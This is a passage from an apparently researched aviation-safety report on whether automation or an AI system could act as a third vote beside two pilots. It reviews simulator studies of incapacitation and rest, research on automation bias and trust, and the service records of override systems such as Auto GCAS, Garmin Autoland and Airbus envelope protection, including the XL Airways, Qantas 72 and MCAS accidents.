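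The other pilot must do more than notice the problem, especially when the failing pilot is the captain. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, lists six steps for the first officer: noticing that something is wrong, describing it, judging the threat, choosing how to intervene, starting to intervene and finally taking command. Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, warned that fear of reprisal would discourage first officers from intervening unless senior management supported them. American's manual required first officers to speak up whenever they believed the captain was endangering the aircraft, but it allowed the captain to disregard what they said.

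Besco, writing when many airliners still carried a flight engineer, also observed that a crew of three could confirm a judgement much as an automatic landing system does. Today a computer could provide some of that confirmation, without having to move the controls, by alerting a hesitant first officer that the flight path is dangerous.

### Flying with one pilot away

*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) reports a joint NASA and FAA study in which 36 airline pilots flew normal flights and system failures in a Boeing 737 simulator. To measure what a second pilot adds, the researchers compared a full crew, a crew with one pilot resting at first, and a pilot alone. Lone pilots reported significantly more work than full crews and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower.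 Pilots in all three arrangements still coped with the failures.

This is encouraging for cases where one pilot collapses and the other is healthy. It is weaker evidence about adding an AI system as a third decision-maker, because the simulated aircraft had ordinary present-day equipment and nobody in it was fighting for the controls.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), a study for EASA, looked more closely at how a crew separates and rejoins in extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). In September 2024, nine crews flew two long-haul scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. The pilot in command always took the rest, so the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, decided when to call him back. Once back, he could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The rule allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, although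 he had not slept.

In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while crosswinds closed Lisbon, the most likely airport for a diversion. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited for the fourth, when a doctor on board wanted an immediate landing. In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second lost fluid just as the captain sat down. The written procedure was to call the captain after the first of these failures, and all nine pilots did so within a few minutes.

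Pilots thus agreed on when to seek help if the rule was clear, but differed widely if it was not. They also mentioned social pressure not to wake a captain unnecessarily. A third voter that intervened only when a pilot asked for help would have the same problem. Measurable triggers would be more dependable, but a captain's confusion is hard to define and may never set one off.

The lone pilots' median rating of mental workload was 3 out of 10 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. Individual ratings of the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because a new warning sounded. A computer monitoring his inputs could have detected the mistake at once, but the warning was enough for him to correct it.

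In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and crews later changed the destination in four of those eight. One pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and found the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. Another crew abandoned Prestwick because its runway was too short. In these cases, the second pilot helped by reopening the question of where to land. A yes-or-no vote on control inputs would not have done that, because an aircraft can fly stably towards the wrong airport.

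Waiting can also cause problems. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland during the captain's 15-minute wait after waking, which made airports in Britain harder to reach. Other captains ignored the waiting rule. In 11 of the 18 runs, the returning pilot entered data or joined in decisions too early. Software that disregarded a captain's vote for a fixed time after waking would therefore often have to block a captain who was already at work.

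EASA's project never simulated the incapacitation of the pilot flying. At a workshop in February 2024, Jan-Philipp Buch explained that this would have required an actor and that the project had chosen to study other events. A representative of the international pilots' federation asked how the team could then judge the risk. *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting* (Ferraiuolo, 2024) records Buch's answer that about ten crews per task could provide examples but no statistically meaningful estimate. An actor would be a poor test of a medical sensor, but could reasonably be used to test how a colleague responds, because the colleague has only behaviour to go on. The European work therefore leaves open how a pilot who has just woken would deal with an ill captain who will not give up control.

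### Waking a resting pilot

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a separate experiment in which five crews came to an Airbus A320 simulator at 3 a.m. The first officer actually slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew. In three crews, the captain woke the first officer early because the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire about four minutes later. In the other two, the fire came about an hour after the first officer woke from a full rest period.

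| Step, in minutes after the fire began | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust reduced to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. One slow crew accounts for most of the difference in the last row, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. With so few crews, they could only describe the results. *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (Buch, 2023) had scheduled 20 of these runs, with ten crews each flying twice as their own comparison, but too few pilots volunteered.

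The times also reflect the performance of the captain, who was already awake, more than that of the woken first officer. One first officer judged himself unfit to act after waking, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. In a vote that included a computer, that first officer would have abstained, leaving only the captain and the computer.

The sleepers woke from light sleep after an average of 38 minutes. People woken from deep sleep may need longer to recover. At the 2024 workshop, Rui Pombal of the International Air Transport Association said that studies consistently find that sleep inertia lasts 30 to 35 minutes. But none of the studies in the project's review had tested pilots or flying tasks, so nobody knows how soon after waking a pilot's vote should count fully.

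The pilot who stays awake can deteriorate too. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and those who flew the full two and a half hours also reported strong boredom. The captains had slept only a few hours beforehand and could not have coffee or food during the experiment, which probably made matters worse. Some moved less or avoided calling air traffic control so they wouldn't wake their colleague. A computer does not tire, so it could be most useful during these hours, even though no majority vote is possible while one pilot sleeps.

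### Matching trust to reliability

A pilot who must respond to a computer's vote, or decide whether to support it, needs a realistic idea of how good the computer is. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Too much trust leads people to rely on the system where it fails, and too little leads them to reject good help.

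A pilot's trust should be calibrated to an AI system's reliability on each task, not just on average. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time about terrain but 60% of the time about routes around storms. A pilot whose trust matches its average accuracy will trust it too little on terrain and too much on storm routes. Lee and See call the ability to distinguish between such cases "resolution." They use "specificity" to describe trust that attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A third voter that worked well in cruise might deserve much less trust just after its airspeed sensors iced over.

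Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, had already named the two kinds of error. Misuse is relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting or switching off automation that would help, which false alarms often encourage. They also called it abuse when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people involved.

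According to Lee and See, people can base trust on a system's performance, on how it works or on what its designers meant it to do. A third voter would give pilots very little performance to judge. If 0.25% of pilots became incapacitated each year, the high estimate used earlier, and every case happened in flight, a pilot would have about a 7% chance of sitting beside a colleague who became incapacitated during a 30-year career. Over the same career, at 700 flight hours a year, a detector with one false alarm per 10,000 hours would raise about two false alarms about the pilot's colleagues.

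Most pilots would therefore see the system intervene wrongly once or twice and never correctly. It would be understandable if they stopped using it, even if it would have saved the few crews that needed it. Simulator training could correct this by showing pilots both good and bad interventions. Fighter pilots are better able to judge Auto GCAS because it has made real rescues, which field studies of their trust in it could draw on.

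### Whether two pilots are two votes

Automation bias takes two forms. An omission error is missing a problem that the automation did not report, and a commission error is following the automation's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simplified flight task with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

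Experienced pilots were no less prone to errors with automation. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots each flew a simplified cockpit simulator alone. They missed about 55% of the automation failures that triggered no alert. They also shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, and two-thirds of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

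In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), pairs of students made omission and commission errors just as often as students working alone. If the two members' misses had been independent, pairs would have missed fewer failures. For example, two people who each miss 55% of failures would both miss only 30% of them (0.55²). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) tested professional two-pilot crews. The bias persisted, and neither training nor on-screen prompts to check the automation reduced it.

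These results weaken the case for treating two pilots as independent checks on a computer. The simplest explanation is that both people relied on the same aid, or that each left the checking to the other. If a false warning deceived both pilots, there would be no correct majority, however the computer voted. The experiments are about 25 years old and used aids that issued fixed messages, so the exact percentages may not apply to an AI system that can explain itself, but neither explanation depends on old technology.

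*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent study with similar findings. It compared individuals and groups who used an AI model to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Crime prediction is very different from flying and allows time for discussion, but the result shows that groups are not necessarily more sceptical of a machine than individuals are.

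Pilots also influence each other's diagnoses. Niedermeier and Buch saw some returning captains work out the hydraulic failure from the displays, while others heard the lone pilot's explanation first. They note that the explanation gave the captain useful history but could also bias him towards the lone pilot's diagnosis. Hearing it first therefore improved the crew's shared understanding but left them with one fewer independent opinion.

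One remedy is to make people give their own answer before they see the computer's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. These measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. In a cockpit, the software could record each pilot's judgement about a diversion before displaying its own. A seizure on approach would leave no time for that, so the computer would have to infer the pilots' votes from their inputs, which it could do only if both were acting on the controls.

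### When a vote takes control and gives it back

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its users did not expect or cannot explain. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots checked basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more often than the small labels that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to confirm the modes they had selected or to notice when the automation changed modes on its own.

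If a vote took control from a pilot, the crew could easily miss a small label on a display. The outvoted pilot, feeling the aircraft fail to respond, might suspect a jammed control and push harder. The other pilot could be surprised as well. If the software treats no stick input as agreement, the pilot monitoring could cast the deciding vote without knowing there was one. Designers could prevent this by requiring a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, but that takes time and fails if the pilot is unconscious.

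Surprise also makes people worse at tasks they know. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise recovering from a stall in a simulator. The pilots then had more trouble following the procedure when a stall was unexpected than when they knew it was coming. An override that handed a healthy first officer a diving aircraft without warning would be a similar surprise. It would be safer for the computer to level the aircraft before handing it over.

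The longer the computer flies, the less the people working with it may know about the flight. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, then made the system fail. People who had relied more on the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. The paper attributes this mainly to people passively watching the system solve a problem instead of working on it themselves. Keeping the healthy pilot involved, for instance by letting that pilot choose the airport while the computer flies, should therefore make a later handover easier.

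Pilots may not realise how much they have missed. Niedermeier and Buch asked both pilots to rate their awareness on a scale from 4 to 70. In the hydraulic scenario, the median was 32.8 for the pilot who had been flying alone and 46.9 for the captain who had just returned. Once the captain was fully back on duty, his median fell to 38.6. The score comes from the formula

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply),

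where demand is how complex and changeable the situation is, and supply is how much attention the pilot has for it. A captain who may only watch probably feels less demand and can score highly without knowing more. In the medical scenario, one returning captain's first choice was Lisbon, because he had not noticed that it was closed. A system that handed back control when a pilot said he was ready would depend on just this kind of self-assessment.

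No single time is long enough for every handover. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car in non-urgent conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute would lose about 22 feet in the shorter time and 300 feet in the longer one. Pilots are trained for takeovers and aircraft usually have more room than cars, so these times should not be applied to a cockpit. But the spread is a reason to have the computer keep flying until a pilot has taken over, instead of giving up control after a countdown.

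After an incapacitation, the computer must return control to the healthy pilot and keep the impaired one from taking it, even though both may be holding their sticks. If it picks the wrong pilot, it gives the aircraft back to the impaired one. None of these experiments tested that choice, because in each one either a single person or a cooperative crew took over.

### Advice from an AI system

Recent trials of AI in the cockpit have mostly avoided these problems by leaving the controls to the pilots. Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School built an iPad assistant. When a pilot describes a fault, it searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds. After work in a simulator, 24 of the school's pilots tried it in flight in a Learjet 25. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that the pilots flew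 two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without, while the team studied their workload, their decisions and how well they diagnosed hard-to-interpret failures.

The team had not finished analysing the results when it announced the trial, so the flights show that such a comparison is feasible but do not yet show a benefit. The participants were military test pilots, who may be better than most pilots at questioning new equipment. The researchers say they worked to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact. They have since built a version that speaks and can process images. In an airliner, spoken advice would conveniently reach both pilots at once, but neither would have a chance to form an independent view first.

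The form of the advice also affects how pilots decide. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots decided on diversions with different kinds of AI support. One kind recommended airports, and another showed them relevant information throughout the flight. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had it together with recommendations. The pilots seemed to value help with gathering information more than another opinion on what to do, which counts slightly against using AI as a third decision-maker.

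Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses tended to appear in decision tasks. The combination did better where the people were more accurate than the AI, apparently because they could tell when to listen to it. This favours giving advice to healthy pilots, who are good at their jobs, but it is less reassuring about a pilot with subtle incapacitation, who may have lost the ability to weigh advice.

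A trial of advice can measure whether pilots decide faster or better with it. A trial of an override must also include cases in which the computer wrongly overrules a healthy pilot who is right. The Stanford flights had no such cases, so even an excellent result would not justify letting the assistant take control. In practice, though, the difference between advice and an override is less sharp. If pilots followed wrong advice as often as the students did in 1999, they would act on it in about two-thirds of cases, without any of the safeguards that engineers would build into an override.

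The pilots in the eMCO simulator asked for both kinds of help. Several wanted a system that would suggest airports after checking the weather and the landing distance. With two hydraulic systems failed, three of the nine crews chose London, about an hour further away, because they had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which still worked. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the omission was an oversight or deliberate caution. A computer could have pointed out the difference reverse thrust would make and left the decision to the crew.

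Crews also missed having a colleague to check irreversible actions, such as shutting down an engine. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that an automated system could check such actions or have to approve them first. Requiring approval would give the computer a veto over a narrow set of commands. A veto on engine shutdowns could have stopped the pilots who acted on a false fire message in 1998, provided the computer checked engine temperature and other evidence instead of relying on the same faulty message.

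## What aircraft systems that already overrule or replace the pilot have done in service

A veto on engine shutdowns would be new, but computers in service already move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's consent. These systems have saved lives and have also contributed to fatal crashes. None decides which of two pilots to follow, so their records are better evidence about overrides than about settling a dispute within a crew.

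### Auto GCAS: pulling up at the last moment

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. They happen when pilots faint under high g-forces, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target.

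The software repeatedly uses the aircraft's position, speed and performance to predict the path of an emergency pull-up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain ahead. When there is almost no room left, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It gives control back to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. This makes it a working example of run-time assurance.

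How long the software can wait depends on how hard the aircraft can pull. If an aircraft dives at a constant speed *v* and an angle γ below the horizon, and pulls *n* times the force of gravity, it loses a height of

(*v*² / *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ) / (*n* − 1)]

before it is level, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. In a 60-degree dive at 1,000 feet per second, a 5 g pull takes about 3,700 feet. At 2.5 g, roughly the most that an airliner's structure is designed for in normal use, the same recovery takes about 8,900 feet. An airliner version would therefore have to act much earlier, when a healthy pilot might still be about to recover unaided.

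Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The warnings and the instructor's orders were correct, but the student could not act on them while he was unconscious.

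In its first save, Auto GCAS recovered an F-16 from a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A pilot attacking a target is awake and working the controls, so this case is closer to the problem of a harmful input than the student's faint was.

The designers gave the system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's task, and prevent collisions. Putting non-interference above collision prevention makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots find it a nuisance and switch it off. Air Combat Command interprets the second rule to mean that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

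An activation that breaks this rule is a "nuisance", which *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines as an unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive intervention. Researchers agree that a nuisance-free intervention must be "timely and aggressive", meaning that it comes late enough that a competent pilot would already have acted, but is forceful enough to succeed. Designers can't eliminate nuisances simply by waiting longer, because a later intervention leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

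Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, though the Arizona student almost certainly would not have. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it was designed for, but the saves alone cannot confirm that figure. There appears to be no public count of nuisance activations in service, and without one, nobody outside the programme can calculate how many unnecessary interventions occur for each save.

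**Pilots' trust.** ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, says that development of the system began in 1983 or earlier and met "fierce resistance" from pilots. It attributes the later growth of trust to interviews and surveys, a design that pilots could understand, and repeated revisions. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided needless interventions, whether training demonstrated its reliability, and whether its recovery resembled what they would have done themselves.

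Operational pilots may judge the system differently from test pilots. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year field study of how their trust developed. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots and found only a medium-sized relationship between how easy they found the system to use and how useful they thought it was. This is unsurprising, because the software runs in the background and gives pilots almost nothing to operate. Airline pilots would have to do much more to work with a third voter.

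### Emergency Autoland and the pilots who were awake

Garmin Emergency Autoland takes over the rest of the flight instead of a single manoeuvre. Garmin, an American avionics company, built it for small private and business aircraft. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), anyone on board can start the system by pressing a button. It can also start by itself if the cabin loses pressure, the pilot does nothing for a long time, or a levelling mode has had to fly the aircraft for a while because it was unstable.

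The system takes control within 10 seconds of a manual start but waits two minutes after an automatic one, which gives a healthy pilot time to stop it. The pilot can also cancel it any time after that by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on its panel.

Once in control, the system sends an emergency code and announces itself by radio. It normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, then heads for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles or its fuel range. It uses satellite navigation and a radio altimeter to land, then brakes to a stop on the runway. It cannot detect other aircraft, and it will land even if something is blocking the runway. The regulator's notice also states that the system does not follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft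 Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers, states that it can follow them. The notice is probably more reliable, unless Garmin has since changed the software.

Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the account of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft began an automatic descent. Autoland then activated, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed there safely.

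Neither pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, the pilots left the system on because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained loss of cabin pressure. They monitored it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept announcing "pilot incapacitation" by radio, even though Autoland had detected only a loss of pressure. A third decision-maker that cancelled pilots' votes on the same evidence would have disqualified two healthy pilots.

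In a short statement reported by Good Morning America (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the autoland system had activated. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* that it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate. The NTSB does not appear to have published a report, so the explanation of the pilots' decision depends on their employer's account.

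The operator also complained that the system was "all-or-nothing". The aviation news site The Air Current reported that the pilots could talk only on the emergency frequency, because changing it would have required cancelling Autoland. Garmin had designed the radio controls mainly for passengers. A healthy pilot might want the computer to fly while he or she talks to controllers and chooses the airport, but the design did not allow this.

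The assumption that nobody aboard can fly also affected Autoland's certification. Phil Straub, a Garmin executive, told The Air Current that the company could certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems because an aircraft that lost its crew would otherwise probably crash. The lower standard is sensible in that situation. If, hypothetically, a passenger alone would land safely one time in ten and Autoland would do so 99 times in 100, using Autoland would cut the risk of a crash from 90% to 1%. But if a healthy crew would crash once in a million landings, handing the same landing to Autoland would multiply the risk by 10,000. Certifying a system to replace an unconscious crew therefore doesn't show that it is reliable enough to overrule a conscious one.

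More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded real-world activation. Taken alone, one success in one attempt is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%. The main reason to trust the system is therefore Garmin's extensive flight test programme.

In at least one recorded incident, Autoland started when it was not wanted. IFATCA reports that an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet as it approached Austin, Texas, in September 2024. According to preliminary data, the impact triggered Autoland twice, for ten seconds each time. The pilot landed normally.

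### Automatic descent on airliners, and DragonFly

Airbus introduced a smaller version of this kind of takeover, automatic emergency descent, on the A350-1000 and later extended it to the A350-900. According to IFATCA, the system alerts the crew to a loss of cabin pressure. If they do not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot, sends an emergency code to air traffic control, and descends to about 10,000 feet, or higher where the terrain requires it. The wait must be short because people have only about 15 to 20 seconds of useful consciousness without oxygen at 40,000 feet.

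Fifteen seconds without a response after a cabin pressure alarm suggests that the crew cannot act. In most other situations, such as ordinary cruise, the same silence would be weak evidence. The automatic descent is useful even if the crew is not incapacitated, because the aircraft needs to descend either way. The system does not land the aircraft, but the descent gives the pilots a chance to recover and continue the flight.

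Other manufacturers chose different manoeuvres. Dassault's business jets turn 90 degrees left and descend to 15,000 feet. An A350 moves about three nautical miles to the right of its route if it is in route-following mode, and continues straight ahead if it is in heading mode. IFATCA notes that there is no international standard, so controllers must predict the path of an aircraft that will not respond to their instructions without knowing which manoeuvre it is programmed to fly.

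Airbus went further with DragonFly, a research project it tested on an A350-1000 and announced in January 2023. In response to a simulated crew incapacitation, the test aircraft planned a diversion that accounted for weather, terrain and restricted airspace. It could also communicate with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. The project also tested taxiing assistance and automatic landing using the aircraft's own sensors. These demonstrations, conducted with test pilots on board, showed that an airliner could carry out a diversion automatically, but not that software could determine when to take control from the crew.

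The work on diversions continues in SOLO, a European research project that Airbus coordinates. In simulations in late 2025, German and Spanish partners examined how controllers should treat an airliner that is landing itself. According to IFATCA, the German team tested keeping other traffic off the runway once the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and the Spanish team suggested 50. At 180 knots, those distances take about 8 and 17 minutes to fly. The margins are this large because an aircraft with current technology cannot be relied on to detect an obstacle on the runway and go around. A false takeover at a busy airport would therefore affect many other flights.

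### Envelope protection: limits that the pilot cannot push through

Envelope protection intervenes far more often than any of these emergency systems, and pilots may not notice when it does. On an Airbus A320 in normal mode, the computers limit bank to 67 degrees and pitch to 30 degrees nose-up and 15 degrees nose-down. They keep the load between −1 g and +2.5 g with the wing flaps retracted. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls.

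When the angle of attack exceeds a set value, angle-of-attack protection makes the stick select an angle of attack directly instead of controlling the pitch manoeuvre as usual. Pulling fully back selects the highest permitted angle, which is just short of a stall. At low speed the system can also apply full thrust. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners make the controls harder to move near a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed it.

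Airbus's hard limits can help a pilot who is acting correctly under great pressure. When birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the limits let the captain hold his stick far back without stalling the A320 as it came down on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. But the NTSB found that the software had also kept him from raising the nose quite as far as he wanted just before touchdown.

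If the computers detect unreliable data, they switch to simpler modes called alternate law and direct law, which remove some or all of the protections. The crew can also force this change by switching off air data units, which supply speed, altitude and angle of attack. Airbus aircraft have three of these units. Switching off units worked on one flight where the protection itself was endangering the aircraft.

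### When two wrong sensors outvoted a right one

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, on 27 November 2008, was a check flight at the end of an A320's lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft with water without properly covering its angle-of-attack sensors. French investigators found that water had entered two of the three sensors and frozen during the flight, leaving both stuck at almost the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading because it differed from the other two.

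The crew did not know this. At low altitude, on the approach to Perpignan, they slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the stall protection, which never acted because the two frozen sensors still showed a safe angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position, and the tail stayed there when the computers dropped to direct law. The captain applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the crew did not do so, and the nose rose to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled again and fell into the sea about a minute after the first warning. All seven people aboard died.

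The crew could have avoided the danger by stopping the test at the published minimum speed, and could have regained control by pushing the nose down and turning the manual trim wheel. The investigators recommended clearer rules for such flights, better training in recovering from an approaching stall, and a study of how crews learn that the flight controls have changed modes.

A similar fault had the opposite effect on Lufthansa Flight 1829. On 5 November 2014, an A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing from Bilbao towards Munich when two angle-of-attack sensors froze. Their readings were harmless at lower speeds, but the angle that triggers stall protection gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Around 31,000 feet, it fell below the frozen readings, and the computers pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

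The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet in roughly a minute. The captain stopped the descent with his stick, but he had to hold it about halfway back to keep the aircraft level. After exchanging messages with the airline's engineers, the crew switched off one of the air data units. That left the computers with one wrong reading and one right one, so there was no majority. They turned off the protection, and the controls became normal enough to fly the aircraft.

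The European regulator soon ordered a procedure for the same emergency. If the nose keeps dropping and pulling back does not stop it, the crew must switch off two of the three air data units at once. This turns the protection off, because the computers keep it on only while at least two units agree. Later orders required airlines to replace sensor types prone to freezing.

On these flights, common-cause failures defeated two-out-of-three voting. Changing the voting rule would not have solved both problems. If the computers had acted whenever any one sensor indicated a stall, the protection would have worked near Perpignan, but a single bad sensor could then have pushed an aircraft's nose down on another flight. If the computers had required all three sensors to agree, Flight 1829 would have stayed level, but one frozen sensor could have disabled the protection when a crew needed it.

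Independent information would have helped more. In steady flight with the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch angle minus the angle of its flight path:

angle of attack ≈ pitch − flight-path angle.

If an aircraft is flying level with its nose 3 degrees up, its angle of attack should be about 3 degrees. Different instruments measure pitch and angle of attack, so a computer can compare the readings to check the angle-of-attack sensors even when two of them agree.

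### Qantas 72: false data that arrived at the wrong moment

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down violently at 37,000 feet. Its three angle-of-attack sensors were working, but one of the three units that process air data had begun to send brief spikes of false values, and some of them passed through a filter meant to remove them.

The flight-control computers compared all three angle-of-attack values with the middle one and normally used the average of values 1 and 2. If either of those two differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They stopped using a unit that stayed wrong for long enough. This worked well for a single spike and for a lasting fault.

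The Australian investigators found that if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. Averaging a spike near 50 degrees with a true angle of about 2 gives 26 degrees, which would be a deep stall. The protection responded with a strong nose-down command. Using the middle value would have removed the spike, but the designers had chosen the average of two for other reasons and relied on the filter to make it safe.

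The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first and lost about 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, though less sharply. Passengers and cabin crew had hit the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. They never had a reliable way to prevent the false commands and could only correct the aircraft's path after each one.

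Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way, then redesigned the software to block the spikes. The investigators could not establish why the unit produced them. They knew of only three such failures in about 128 million hours of unit operation, and only one had led to a violent pitch-down. A simulator trial of ordinary length would almost certainly have missed a failure this rare. A third voter could have a similar timing fault, in which its software handles each bad input correctly but fails when two arrive a particular fraction of a second apart.

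### MCAS: one sensor and no vote

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, with no vote among sensors. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, and MCAS was meant to make it feel like earlier 737s. If the measured angle of attack rose too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, the software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.

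The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up with a switch on the control column, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals.

On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed back less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault while an off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit. They cut the power to the trim motor, reportedly at his suggestion, and reached their destination. The third opinion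 helped, but it came from a person who had no controls to operate and was free to think about the problem.

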